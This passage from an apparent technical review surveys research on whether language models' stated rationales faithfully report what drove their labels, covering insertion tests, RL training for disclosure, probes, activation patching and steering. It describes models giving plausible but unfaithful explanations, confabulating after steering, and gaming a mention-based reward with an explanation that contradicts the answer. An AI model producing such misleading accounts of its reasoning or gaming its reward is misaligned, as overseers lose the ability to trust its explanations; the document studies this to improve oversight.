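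Siegel and colleagues address this problem with a score called F-AUROC. They ask the same model for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plot h against f for each length. The score is the area under the outer boundary of these points, and it ranges from 0.5 for no information to 1 for perfect discrimination. With a single point, the score is (1 + h − f)/2, which is 0.78 in the example and does not depend on q.

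### Larger models and the plausibility problem

Across Siegel and colleagues' experiments, Phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in the original CCT, while the older mention rate accounted for 9%. All the scores were higher for more accurate models and, within each model family, for larger ones.

Siegel and colleagues suggest that larger models may not actually be better at reporting the causes of their labels. Their datasets consist of common-sense tasks, on which a competent model and a person may well rely on the same words. A model trained to write plausible explanations would then mention those words without any insight into its own processing. Consistent with this, models that imitated human-written explanations did about as well overall as models trained to follow instructions, although which group did better varied by dataset.

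When nobody would expect a word to matter, a rationale can sound plausible without mentioning it, even if that word changed the label. In one item, a man sweeps the ground while someone else enters a building, and the question is whether the man is outdoors. Qwen gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When "greyish" was inserted before "building", it gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8% and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. That reason is sensible, but it applied equally before the insertion, so it doesn't explain why the label changed.

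### Training models to mention what influenced them

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used the test as a training signal. They trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with 8 billion parameters, on two kinds of insertion: a random word, usually an adverb or adjective, and an opinion recommending a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

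In the running example, the question is why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Suppose the model answers "to be helpful", but switches to "to take credit" when the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. The explanation should then mention "secretly". If adding the word doesn't change the answer, the explanation should leave it out. The reward is 1 if the explanation follows this rule and 0 if it doesn't.

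For each prompt, the model wrote 16 explanations of an answer it had already given, and GRPO reinforced those with above-average rewards. Half the training examples contained influential insertions, so always mentioning the insertion would earn the reward only half the time, as would never mentioning it. The training questions came from e-SNLI and Social-IQA, a set of questions about social situations. Cheah and colleagues then measured Phi-CCT on new questions from these datasets and on two held-out tasks, ComVE and StrategyQA:

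| Model and training | Random words, familiar tasks | Random words, held-out tasks | Opinions, familiar tasks | Opinions, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 0.048 | −0.073 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| Llama, trained on random words | 0.536 | 0.070 | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Llama, trained on opinions | 0.178 | 0.108 | 0.664 | 0.246 |
| Qwen, untrained | 0.210 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 0.048 |
| Qwen, trained on random words | 0.404 | 0.093 | 0.069 | 0.138 |
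| Qwen, trained on opinions | 0.208 | 0.115 | 0.607 | 0.691 |

Training clearly works for the same kind of insertion on familiar tasks, but the results are uneven beyond that. The 0.691 on held-out tasks applies only to Qwen with inserted opinions, and Llama reached 0.246 on the same test. When the inserted text was random words, neither model did much better on held-out tasks than before training.

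Training on one kind of insertion transfers little to the other. The main exception is Llama's score of 0.178, which Cheah and colleagues take as a sign that the model learned a general rule linking influence to disclosure. In the text, they attribute this score to training on random words and testing on opinions, but their table shows the reverse. The score in the direction they describe was only 0.057, barely above the untrained model's 0.038. This weakens their argument that random words teach the rule better because they follow no fixed template.

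The high scores for opinions may also require less self-knowledge than they seem to. The model can see its own answer when it writes the explanation, and the inserted opinion always recommends a wrong answer. A model that is usually right will seldom give that answer unless the opinion swayed it. It could therefore score well by mentioning the teacher whenever their answers match, and an outsider could do the same without knowing anything about the model's processing. This rule doesn't help with random words because they recommend no answer, which would fit their poor results on held-out tasks. Cheah and colleagues don't test this possibility.

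### Checks for gaming

Cheah and colleagues did check for two other shortcuts. A model might copy much of the prompt to make sure it mentions the insertion, but the overlap between prompts and explanations didn't rise noticeably when the models correctly mentioned an influential insertion. A model might also write less to avoid unnecessary mentions, and explanations did become shorter, especially when they left the insertion out. The reward is meant to discourage irrelevant mentions, so shorter explanations aren't necessarily cheating, but they may give a reviewer less context.

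A more basic problem is that the reward depends only on whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. In one published example, Remy is in a hurry to give directions and "cut to the chase", and the model must choose what Remy will want to do next. Inserting "tutorially" into one of the options changed Llama's answer to making sure that the directions were accurate. After training on random words, Llama's explanation was that Remy would be brief, "without worrying about making sure they are accurate" or organised in a "tutorially fashion". This explanation contradicts Llama's answer but earns the full reward because it contains "tutorially". The kind of verifier described earlier would have detected the contradiction.

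The influence labels may also be out of date, because Cheah and colleagues computed them once, before training, and training may change which insertions affect the model's answers. They acknowledge that some of the improvement could come from the model's decisions shifting to match the old labels. They also did not measure whether training made the models less accurate.

### Predicting influence without mentioning it

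In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained the models to predict, with a "Yes" or "No", whether a given insertion had changed their decision, rewarding correct answers. On familiar tasks, the correlation between Qwen's predictions and the actual influence rose from 0.24 to 0.55 for random words, and from about zero to 0.59 for opinions. (The figures for Llama differ between the text and the table, though its best scores exceed 0.6.) On held-out tasks, Qwen's correlations were only 0.12 and 0.13.

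Yet when these models had to explain their answers, they usually didn't mention the inserted word that had influenced them. They often gave generic statements, such as that the word didn't affect the decision.

The yes-or-no question identifies the inserted word, so the model only has to judge whether that word affected the label. To write an explanation, the model has to find the influential word in the whole prompt. A model could be fairly good at answering the question and still have no way of searching for causes when it writes an explanation.

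The training also affected only the answer to one question. It didn't reward the model for using the same information in an explanation, where the model already tends to give reasons that people find plausible. "I chose this because the sentence said 'tutorially'" is not a plausible reason, even if it is the true one. Cheah and colleagues think reinforcement learning generalised better because it acted on the explanations themselves. They couldn't rule out another possible cause, that training on one-word answers taught the models to stop writing too soon.

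### Letting the model name the cause

In all these tests the researcher chooses the change, but a model can also propose it, as in the redaction test in the previous section. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama and Qwen models to label a film review or a pair of sentences, then make the smallest edit that would change their own label. Each model then labelled the edited text. The faithfulness score is the share of edits that changed the label.

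Larger models did much better. The correlation between size and this score was 0.87, and the score rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Larger models also made more of their edits within the evidence that people had marked.

A failed edit is stronger evidence that a model lacks self-knowledge than a successful edit is that the model has it. Changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" throughout a film review will reverse the label of almost any competent classifier, whatever the original label was based on. The larger models may therefore succeed partly because they are better at writing text that clearly belongs to the other class.

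With one prompt, the models had to identify the main reason for their label before editing the text. Their edits became smaller and closer to the evidence human annotators had marked, but changed the label less often. Scoring the explanations only by their match with that evidence would therefore have favored the less faithful ones.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared the reason a model gives with one inferred from its other decisions. Their models chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option had a low, medium or high rating on four attributes, and the model named the attribute that mattered most. Freedman and Toni then fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices on 400 problems:

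log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + Σ βⱼdⱼ,

where p is the probability of choosing option A, dⱼ is A's advantage over B on attribute j in rating levels, and βⱼ is the weight of that attribute. The inferred reason is the attribute whose βⱼdⱼ most favours the predicted choice.

Suppose the weights for drugs are 1.5 for efficacy, 1.0 for safety, 0.8 for durability and 0.5 for adherence, and β₀ is zero. Drug A is two levels better on efficacy, one level better on durability, one level worse on safety and equal on adherence. The contributions are 3.0, 0.8, −1.0 and 0, which add up to 2.8, so the probability of choosing A is 94%. Efficacy contributes the most, so it is the inferred reason. If the model says durability mattered most, the stated and inferred reasons disagree.

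On new problems, the regressions predicted 80.4% of choices, but the attribute the model named matched the inferred one only 61.0% of the time. Freedman and Toni call this "superficial belief", meaning the models behave as if they had stable local priorities but can only partly report them.

Some of the mismatch reflects near ties, where naming either attribute would be reasonable. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gap between the top two contributions, the stated and inferred reasons disagreed 42.0% of the time, compared with 11.0% in the quarter with the largest gap. (These figures use the model's actual choice instead of the predicted one.)

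The regression could also be wrong about the reason, so Freedman and Toni checked it by changing the input. In 314 cases where the attribute inferred by the regression differed from the one the model stated, removing the inferred attribute changed the choice 59.2% of the time, while removing the stated one changed it 36.0% of the time. Both figures probably include some changes that would have happened anyway, because the models' choices also varied between repeated runs. The difference still suggests that the inferred attribute usually mattered more, though the stated one may have mattered too. When a plainly irrelevant attribute, "packaging symmetry" or "label border thickness", replaced durability, the models named the replacement in at most 0.3% of cases.

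### Cues that vary in practice

Words like "tutorially" almost never occur in real inputs. Siegel and colleagues had a model rank random insertions by naturalness and kept the top 5%, because many in the top 20% were still very unnatural. This makes the sentences more natural, but a test that inserts odd adverbs still may not show whether a model's rationale would mention an applicant's name or a user's account history when either affected the decision.

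Insertion tests can also miss causes because of redundancy, as deletion tests do. If a text already contains an insult, adding another may not change the label, even though insults affect it. An insertion may also change the label indirectly, by leading the model to give more weight to other words. Atanasova and colleagues assume that such indirect effects are rare and that the explanation should mention the insertion even when they occur.

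Cues that occur in practice can have large effects. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, studied five small language models as judges of paired summaries. In most tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so they were similar in quality. The researchers labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by an older program. They first swapped the labels, then revealed the true ones. The judges changed their verdict in 76–85% of cases. When the judges first had to write notes with quotations, and could score the summaries only from those notes, they changed it in 5–22%.

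The notes helped partly because they led the judges to declare ties. When the texts had no source labels, judges that wrote notes called 82–94% of the pairs equal, while judges that gave only a verdict almost never did. A judge that has to pick a winner between two equivalent texts can easily base its choice on a source label.

Tapwal and colleagues also examined the judges' explanations but didn't count how often the explanations mentioned the label. They report that explanations changed greatly even when the verdict stayed the same, with an average distance of 0.75–0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, a distance that large would require the two explanations to have strongly opposed numerical representations, which is implausible for two texts about the same summaries. The study is therefore much better evidence that labels influence verdicts than that explanations leave out this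 influence.

The most realistic example comes from hate speech classification. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) used 421 sentence templates, 325 of them hateful, from HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech classifiers. Each template has seven versions that differ only in the group they name. Four language models labelled every version and gave a reason for each label.

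Wang and Song measure unequal treatment by taking a model's error for one group on each template, subtracting the average error for the other six groups, and averaging the differences over all templates. A hateful sentence that a model misses only when it is about women adds 1 to the total for women. If the model also misses the sentence for three of the other six groups, it adds 0.5. Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95%.

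The rationales changed along with the labels. Hy4's rationale for "I really can't stand women like you" described it as "personal dislike toward a specific individual". When the same sentence was about trans people, the rationale called it hate speech that targeted them as a group. The rationales differed in this way for 22 of the 30 templates in which Hy4 missed the hate speech against women but detected it against at least one other group.

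Each of these rationales supports its own label, so a verifier would pass both, and either would look reasonable to a reviewer who saw only one case. The problem appears only when the two are compared, because "like you" points to an individual in both sentences, but the model treats this as decisive in only one. Wang and Song treat the rationales as the model's stated criteria, without assuming they are faithful, and this is enough to show that the model applies those criteria unevenly.

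Some of the contrast may come from the wording. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, while "that trans person" draws attention to a group, so a threat against "that woman" may have nothing to do with her sex. But that doesn't explain why Hy4 missed "Women are just so sickening."

Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but Hy4's gap for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. The definition doesn't mention immigrants, and the gap for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 now missed 13 sentences that it had caught before, and here its rationales did report what had changed the label, citing the absence of immigrants from the definition.

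### What counts as a mention

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that tests of this kind measure only a model's self-consistency. The tests also depend on deciding whether a rationale mentions the insertion, which is often unclear.

Most of the studies search the rationale for the inserted word or a related form, which misses synonyms and descriptions. The search also counts a statement that the word is irrelevant as a mention, even though it denies the influence the test is meant to detect. Atanasova and colleagues checked 800 cases by hand and found no paraphrases of the inserted words, but their T5 models wrote short explanations in the style of the training data, and newer models paraphrase much more freely.

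In one of Cheah and colleagues' published examples, the question is whether a model posing as a soccer player is doing a shoot. Before training, Qwen answered "yes", but when the question said "smilingly doing a shoot", it answered "maybe". Its explanation was that the second sentence "introduces the idea of smiling", which the first sentence doesn't confirm. This clearly explains why the answer changed, but the program recorded no mention of the inserted word and gave a reward of 0. After training on opinions, Qwen gave almost the same explanation but included the word "smilingly", and the reward was 1. Some of the measured gains may therefore come from repeating the inserted word exactly, and a check on overall overlap with the prompt wouldn't detect the addition of one word.

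A language model could judge mentions by meaning instead. Siegel and colleagues tried this, but their early results suggested it was difficult and might introduce new errors. The judge would have to decide whether "the idea of smiling" refers to "smilingly", and whether the rationale presents the word as a reason for the label or only repeats it while describing the input.

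## Testing whether label and rationale share the same internal basis

Insertion tests compare a model's inputs with its outputs, so they give only indirect evidence about the computation that connects them. A model that produced its label and rationale by separate routes could still do well on these tests if both routes responded to the same words. Besides their experiments with pipelines, Wiegreffe and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a joint model's label and rationale depend on the same processing. These tests are now mostly of historical interest, but later work on models' internals deals with the same problems.

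The model was T5-Base, trained to write the label, then the word "explanation", then the rationale.

### Robustness equivalence

T5 turns each input token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. The first test adds random noise with variance σ² to every embedding and checks whether the label and the rationale fail at the same noise level:

1. Run the trained model on the test set with a given amount of noise.
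2. Count how many labels change, and how many are still correct.
3. Score the rationales by their accuracy gain, which is how much they improve a second model's predictions of the correct label from the input.
4. Repeat with more noise, and compare the levels at which labels and rationales deteriorate.

If only one of the two outputs survives a given level, Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms behind them can't be strongly associated.

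With σ² up to 15, the model answered the hamburger question from CoS-E with "have fun" and gave sensible rationales, for example that eating a hamburger with friends is fun. At a σ² of 20, it no longer gave a usable answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". Across CoS-E v1.0, accuracy fell most steeply between 15 and 20, and the rationale score was lowest at 20. Results were similar on the other two datasets.

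The rationale score then rose again, although the rationales kept getting worse. Wiegreffe and colleagues think the second model stopped using the rationales once they were complete gibberish and relied on the input again, which would bring the score back towards zero. They therefore treat all rationales beyond the score's lowest point as unstable.

The two measurements are not fully independent. The model writes its label before its rationale, and if the rationale supports a wrong label, it will mislead a second model used to predict the correct one. The rationale score therefore falls when labels are wrong, even if the rationale's only connection to the label is the label's text. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that a low score can come from wrong labels as well as bad rationales.

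Formatting failures also account for some of the joint collapse. At high noise levels, the model stopped writing the word that separates the label from the rationale, so the scoring program counted its answers as wrong and accuracy fell to zero instead of to chance.

Noise can also damage the model's general grasp of the task, and the label and rationale may well then fail together, however loosely they are connected. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, compared noise with replacing a few words in ComVE, the task about statements that defy common sense. When they replaced words so that an illogical statement became logical, a small Gemma 2 model switched its answer, as it should. When they added noise instead, the model gave both answers about the same probability.

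Failing the test isn't conclusive either. A rationale is a whole sentence and a label is only a word or two, so noise too weak to change the label might still garble a faithful rationale.

### Feature importance agreement

The second test asks whether the input words that matter for the label also matter for the rationale. It measures importance with gradients. If x_i is the embedding of input token i, and l is the score the model gives to an output token just before converting scores to probabilities, the gradient of l with respect to x_i lists how fast l changes as each number in x_i changes. The importance of token i is the sum of the absolute values in that list:

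a_i(l) = ‖∇l with respect to x_i‖₁

Adding this up over the tokens of each output gives two importance scores for every input token:

a_i(label) = Σ a_i(l_k) over the tokens k of the label

a_i(rationale) = Σ a_i(l_k) over the tokens k of the rationale.

Suppose embeddings had only three numbers, and the gradient of the label's score was (0.3, −0.5, 0.1) for "friends" and (0.1, 0, −0.1) for "while". Summing the absolute values gives importance scores of 0.9 and 0.2. Without absolute values, the scores would be −0.1 and 0, because positive and negative effects cancel. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried both versions, and absolute values worked better.

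Gradients can be a poor guide to importance, so they first ran a check called remove and retrain. They masked the top-scoring 10%, 20% or 30% of tokens in every training and test example, trained a new model on the masked text, and compared its performance with that of a model trained on text with the same share of tokens masked at random. If masking the top-scoring tokens lowers performance more, those tokens matter. Retraining has the same advantage and drawback here as in the deletion tests.

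Both sets of scores passed. Wiegreffe and colleagues then masked the tokens most important for the label and measured rationale quality, and masked the tokens most important for the rationale and measured label accuracy. On all three datasets, both kinds of masking hurt performance more than random masking did. On CoS-E v1.0, masking the tokens important for the rationale lowered label accuracy less than masking those important for the label, as one would expect if the two sets of tokens only partly overlap.

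This test is easy to pass. Inputs in CoS-E v1.0 average about 14 tokens, so masking 10% removes one or two of them. Random masking will often remove a word like "the", while masking by gradient score is more likely to remove "hamburger" or "friends". Losing words like these would hurt performance more than losing "the" on almost any two tasks based on the same short question. A model trained to answer the question and also translate it into French might pass, even though the translation doesn't explain the answer.

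### The same words used differently

Wiegreffe and colleagues describe their tests as a sanity check for properties that are necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Suppose one part of a moderation model removes the barbecue comment because it treats "new restaurant" as a sign of advertising. A separate, unconnected part responds to the same two words by writing that the comment insults the restaurant's staff. Masking "new restaurant" disrupts both outputs, and so does adding enough noise to make the words unrecognisable. The model therefore passes both tests, even though its rationale gives the wrong reason for the label.

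Later methods compare the two outputs in more detail. CC-SHAP uses a different way of scoring input words, while Yeo and colleagues also compare layers inside the model. They use activation patching, where activations are the numbers that a network computes for each token at each layer. They run the model on the original text and save its activations, then run it on an altered text that should get a different answer. Finally, they run the altered text again with one saved activation put in place of the new one. The effect of that activation is

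p(original output | altered text, patched) − p(original output | altered text).

If the model gives "remove" a probability of 0.2 for the altered barbecue comment, and patching one activation raises this to 0.6, the effect is 0.4. Repeating this for every layer and each token from the altered words onwards gives one grid of effects for the answer and another for the explanation. The faithfulness score is the cosine similarity of the two grids, which is 1 if they have the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated. Three sizes of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model scored between 0.11 and 0.51 on three tasks, so the patterns overlapped only partly.

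Even a score of 1 would show only that the same places in the network matter for both outputs. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroFaith*, object that such comparisons ignore what the activations represent, and they test the content of the explanation instead. Another model picks out the concepts that an explanation cites. For each concept, they subtract the average activation on texts without it from the average on texts with it. They then remove growing amounts of this difference from the model's activations and fit a line to the probability of the label:

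p = β₀ + β₁λ,

where λ runs from 0 (nothing removed) to 1. The faithfulness score is the share of cited concepts with a significant effect. An explanation that cites four concepts, three of which affect the label, scores 0.75. (The published rule counts only positive slopes, which would mean that removing a concept made the label more likely. Presumably the sign is reversed in practice.)

On news topics, the average scores of four models ranged from 54.6% to 96.0% for explanations of correct labels and from 65.1% to 92.3% for explanations of wrong labels. This test would detect the invented insult to the staff if "insult" had no effect on the label. But the main results don't include scores for concepts that the explanations left out, so a high score could mean that nearly any news concept affects the label.

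### Decoding a label and changing it

Activations can contain information about a label without affecting the label. Researchers usually look for such information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is decodable. A probe could probably detect from a model's activations on the barbecue comment that the comment is about food, but that information may not affect the model's decision about whether to remove it. To find out, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the label changes.

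Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, compare the two kinds of evidence. Their models process a rationale and then write a claim, which plays the part of the label. During training, a linear classifier tries to predict the correct claim from the average of the activations over the rationale. Its error, called the consistency loss, is part of what training minimises:

L = L(text) + λ₁L(claim) + λ₂L(consistency).

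In one setting, GPT-2 had to state whether Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, would accept a given proof. With the consistency loss, the classifier recovered the verdict from the rationale's activations in all 200 test cases, but the model wrote the correct verdict in only 64% of them, so it often failed to use information that could be decoded from its activations.

The classifier may have recognised only the wording of the rationale. When Ananthula and Kumarappan paired valid proofs with rationales for rejecting them, and invalid proofs with rationales for accepting them, the classifier's prediction matched the rationale every time and the proof in only 1% of cases. Such a classifier is much like a verifier, because it detects which label the text supports.

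Ananthula and Kumarappan's causal evidence comes from a synthetic task with eight possible states, each with its own rationales and claim. A baseline trained without the consistency loss wrote the right claim every time, but the classifier got only 8.8% of claims right from the baseline's rationale activations. They conclude that the baseline had stopped using the rationale and that its representation of the rationale didn't encode the label.

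The 8.8% is weak evidence for this because nothing trains the classifier without the consistency loss, and guessing among eight states would be right 12.5% of the time. The paper doesn't report training a separate probe on the baseline, which would have shown whether the baseline contained the information.

Patching gives a better answer. They ran each model on an example with one state, saved its activations over the rationale after the first of its two layers, and inserted them into a run on an example with another state. They then checked which state's claim the model wrote:

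| Consistency loss applied to | Claim followed the inserted activations |
|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 20 of 64 (31%) |
| Earlier tokens | 47 of 64 (73%) |
| Whole sequence | 48 of 64 (75%) |
| Rationale | 57 of 64 (89%) |

The consistency loss made the claim depend more on the rationale's activations. But the baseline's activations also changed the claim in 20 cases, so they must have carried some information about it.

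When Ananthula and Kumarappan patched the activations after the second layer instead, no claim changed in any model. The second layer is the last, so the new activations could not reach the position where the model writes the claim. If the classifier reads the output of the last layer, as such classifiers usually do, it decoded the claim perfectly from activations that could no longer affect it. A patch can therefore change nothing because the researcher applied it too late, even if the information mattered earlier.

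The percentages shouldn't be applied to ordinary classifiers, because the model had two layers and was trained on templates in which each rationale determines one claim. Real rationales are much less regular, and a large model has many more ways to get from the input to the label.

In another experiment, which is closer to ordinary use, Ananthula and Kumarappan had a model label the properties of short programs and describe the programs in prose. The classifier reached 98.6% accuracy, and the model's labels were almost always right when they reran the experiment with a standard tokenizer. Yet for a program that sorts a list, the model labelled the running time correctly and then wrote that the program adds up the list in a single pass. They had deliberately trained it on explanations of the wrong programs, so the error reflected its training. Multiplying the weight of the consistency loss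 by 10,000 didn't help, because the classifier was soon perfect and the loss had nothing left to correct. The experiment shows that the loss can't overcome bad training text, but it doesn't show that explanations would still be wrong if the training text were right.

### Answers decodable before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether a model that writes its rationale first already has a label before it starts writing. They used five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four yes-or-no tasks: spotting anachronisms, checking a conclusion about the order of objects, judging whether an action is socially acceptable, and judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

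The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and Cox and colleagues recorded the activations at the colon, before the model had written anything. Using 500 training examples per task, they averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and those it went on to answer "no". The probe is the difference between the averages:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no).

The score for a new question is the cosine similarity between its activations and w. The reported metric is the AUC, which is the probability that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case. Suppose two "yes" cases score 0.6 and 0.2, and two "no" cases score 0.3 and −0.1. The "yes" case scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 expected by chance.

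Cox and colleagues also tested how much the answers depended on the reasoning. They took correct answers and replaced the reasoning with three dots, or with a slightly edited version that implied the opposite answer. The table averages accuracy and AUC over the five models and gives the range for the other tests:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed: reasoning removed | Answers changed: reasoning reversed |
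|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.996 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.996 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.910 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.748 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe seems to detect the model's own leaning, not just the correct answer. The smallest Qwen model got only 67.2% of the anachronism questions right, but the probe predicted the model's answers with an AUC of 0.988. A probe that tracked only the truth would have had an AUC of about 0.67 if the model's errors were evenly spread.

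Cox and colleagues say that answers are generally less decodable on tasks where reasoning helps more. The logic task fits this pattern, but the sport task doesn't fit well, because reasoning helped about as much there and the answers were much easier to decode. On the logic task, the larger Gemma model gained the most from reasoning (24 points) and had the highest AUC (0.878).

They also take the small effect of removing the reasoning as direct evidence that the answer existed beforehand, but it shows only that the model doesn't need the reasoning. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model kept all its logic answers without the reasoning, although its AUC on that task was only 0.690. It could probably work out these answers when it had to give them.

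### Steering the answer

To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to the activations at every position after the prompt:

new activation = old activation + αw.

A positive α pushes the answer towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". The comparison used random vectors of the same length at right angles to w. Steering along w changed more answers than the random vectors did, especially in the larger models. Strong random vectors still changed about half the answers, as would happen if the model were guessing.

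In one example, the model had correctly called a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi shooting a free throw implausible. When it was steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible.

GPT-5-mini then classified the reasoning in cases where steering had produced a wrong answer, by judging whether it contained a false premise and whether the answer followed:

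| | Answer follows | Answer doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
| At least one false premise | Confabulation | Hallucination |

The Messi case is an example of confabulation. In a case of non-entailment, a model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. In a random sample of 200 classifications, 108 were hallucination, 47 confabulation, 40 non-entailment and 5 sound reasoning. Cox and colleagues emphasise confabulation and non-entailment, but hallucination was more common than both together. When GPT-5-mini classified the same 200 cases again, it gave the same result in 81.5%.

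A verifier would detect the non-entailment but accept the confabulated rationale, because a sentence about a basketball player shooting a free throw is plausible.

It is harder to tell how steering changed the answers. Cox and colleagues argue that non-entailment shows that the answer bypassed the written reasoning. But they acknowledge that, because they also steered the tokens where the model writes its answer, they may only have pushed it towards "yes" or "no" at the end. Confabulation is equally consistent with the answer depending on the written reasoning, since steering may have made the model write a false premise and then draw its answer from it. Stopping the steering just before the answer would help distinguish these possibilities.

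### Consequences for writing the rationale first

In many classification tasks, as in the social acceptability task, the model makes a quick judgement about a short text. A moderation model may therefore strongly favour one label before it writes its rationale, so putting the rationale first doesn't guarantee that the label depends on it.

The leaning may not be final, though. Answers about anachronisms could be decoded almost perfectly in advance, but reversing the reasoning changed more than half of them in every model. The rationale can therefore change a label, even if it seldom does. Someone who runs a classifier can test for this without access to its activations by removing some rationales and reversing others. If the label stays the same when the rationale is removed but changes when it is reversed, the model doesn't need the rationale to choose the label, but the rationale can still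 influence it.

The results may not carry over to models trained to reason at length. When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on one such model, GPT-OSS 20B, its answers were much less decodable in advance, except on anachronisms, and steering along w had little more effect than random steering.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, got a different result with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Before the model wrote any reasoning, they predicted whether it would call an external tool, such as a search function, with an AUC above 0.9. At the strongest setting, steering changed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. In one example, a user asked a model to play a song when the only available tool set the volume. The model normally declined, but when steered towards using a tool, it reasoned its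 way to setting the volume to 100.

Steering worked better when Qwen3-4B reasoned than when it answered directly. On one benchmark, it made the model call a tool in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. If the reasoning only justified a decision the model had already made, it shouldn't have made this much difference. However, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered every token, so longer responses also received more steering.

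Task difficulty probably matters more than whether the model was trained to reason. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions that mainly require recall, a probe could decode the final answer long before a second model could infer it from the written reasoning. On hard science questions that take several steps, the written reasoning seemed to contribute to the answer. The models backtracked almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large shift in the expected answer, so the backtracking seems to reflect real uncertainty. A comment that plainly breaks a rule is probably more like the recall questions, while one that is acceptable only under an exception to an exception may be more like the science questions.

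## How far the measurements agree and can be trusted

Researchers usually validate a measurement by comparing it with something they already know. This works for support, because people can read a rationale and say which label it supports, but not for faithfulness, because nobody can observe the reasons that led a model to its label. To validate a measure of faithfulness, researchers can instead check whether it behaves sensibly in cases with an obvious answer, compare it with other measures, or build models whose reasons they know.

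### FRAME

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, proposed three axioms that any measure of rationale-label consistency should satisfy:

1. **The label itself gets the top score.** If the "rationale" is just the model's predicted label, nothing can be more consistent with that label, so no other rationale should score higher.
2. **The score follows meaning.** Rewording the restated label should hardly change the score, but replacing it with text that means something else should change it a lot.
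3. **The score doesn't depend on how good the model is.** A restated label is equally consistent whether it is right or wrong. Its score should therefore stay steady when the model has less training data, noisier training labels or fewer parameters, and should be the same for correct and incorrect predictions.

They applied these axioms to four versions of simulatability. Each version measures how many percentage points a rationale adds to a simulator's accuracy in predicting the label, but the simulators differ. These are the results on e-SNLI when the rationale is the restated label:

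| Simulator | Gain from the label (axiom 1) | Change when the meaning changes (axiom 2) | Gap between right and wrong predictions (axiom 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | −7.3 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
| Pretrained, learned the correct labels | −1.7 | 40.5 | 20.2 |
| Pretrained, learned the classifier's labels | 9.1 | 5.2 | 33.0 |
| Not pretrained, learned the classifier's labels | 54.8 | 40.8 | 1.9 |

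The classifier always predicts its own label from the input, so when it serves as the simulator, adding a rationale can only lower its accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues used the second version, and the third is close to Hase and colleagues' version. Chan and colleagues introduced the fourth, which did best on the first and third axioms across e-SNLI and both versions of CoS-E. It did worse on the second axiom on CoS-E, where changing the meaning moved its score by about 26 points, compared with 83 to 84 for the simulator that had learned the correct labels. None of the three older versions satisfied all the axioms.

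The fourth version succeeded partly because its simulator had low accuracy without the rationale. A gain of 54.8 points is possible only if the simulator got fewer than half the labels right without it. A pretrained simulator can probably predict most e-SNLI labels from the two sentences, which leaves little room for any rationale to help. This would also explain the gap between right and wrong predictions. A good simulator already predicts the correct label, so a rationale that restates the model's label helps more when that label is wrong.

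A study in which five people predicted a model's answers to 50 CoS-E questions shows the same effect. Chan and colleagues imitated a simulator without pretraining by moving every letter one place along the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". Seeing the model's answer raised accuracy by 71.6 points with the coded text and 51.6 with plain English, since people who can't read a question gain more from seeing the answer.

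More fundamentally, the first axiom rewards consistency with the label and so treats the bare label as the ideal rationale, while RORA was designed to reward new grounds for the label and give the bare label a low score. A measure that meets one of these standards should therefore fail the other. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a restated label reveals very little about anyone's reasoning, and conclude that evaluation should move beyond rationale-label consistency.

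### Self-consistency and CC-SHAP

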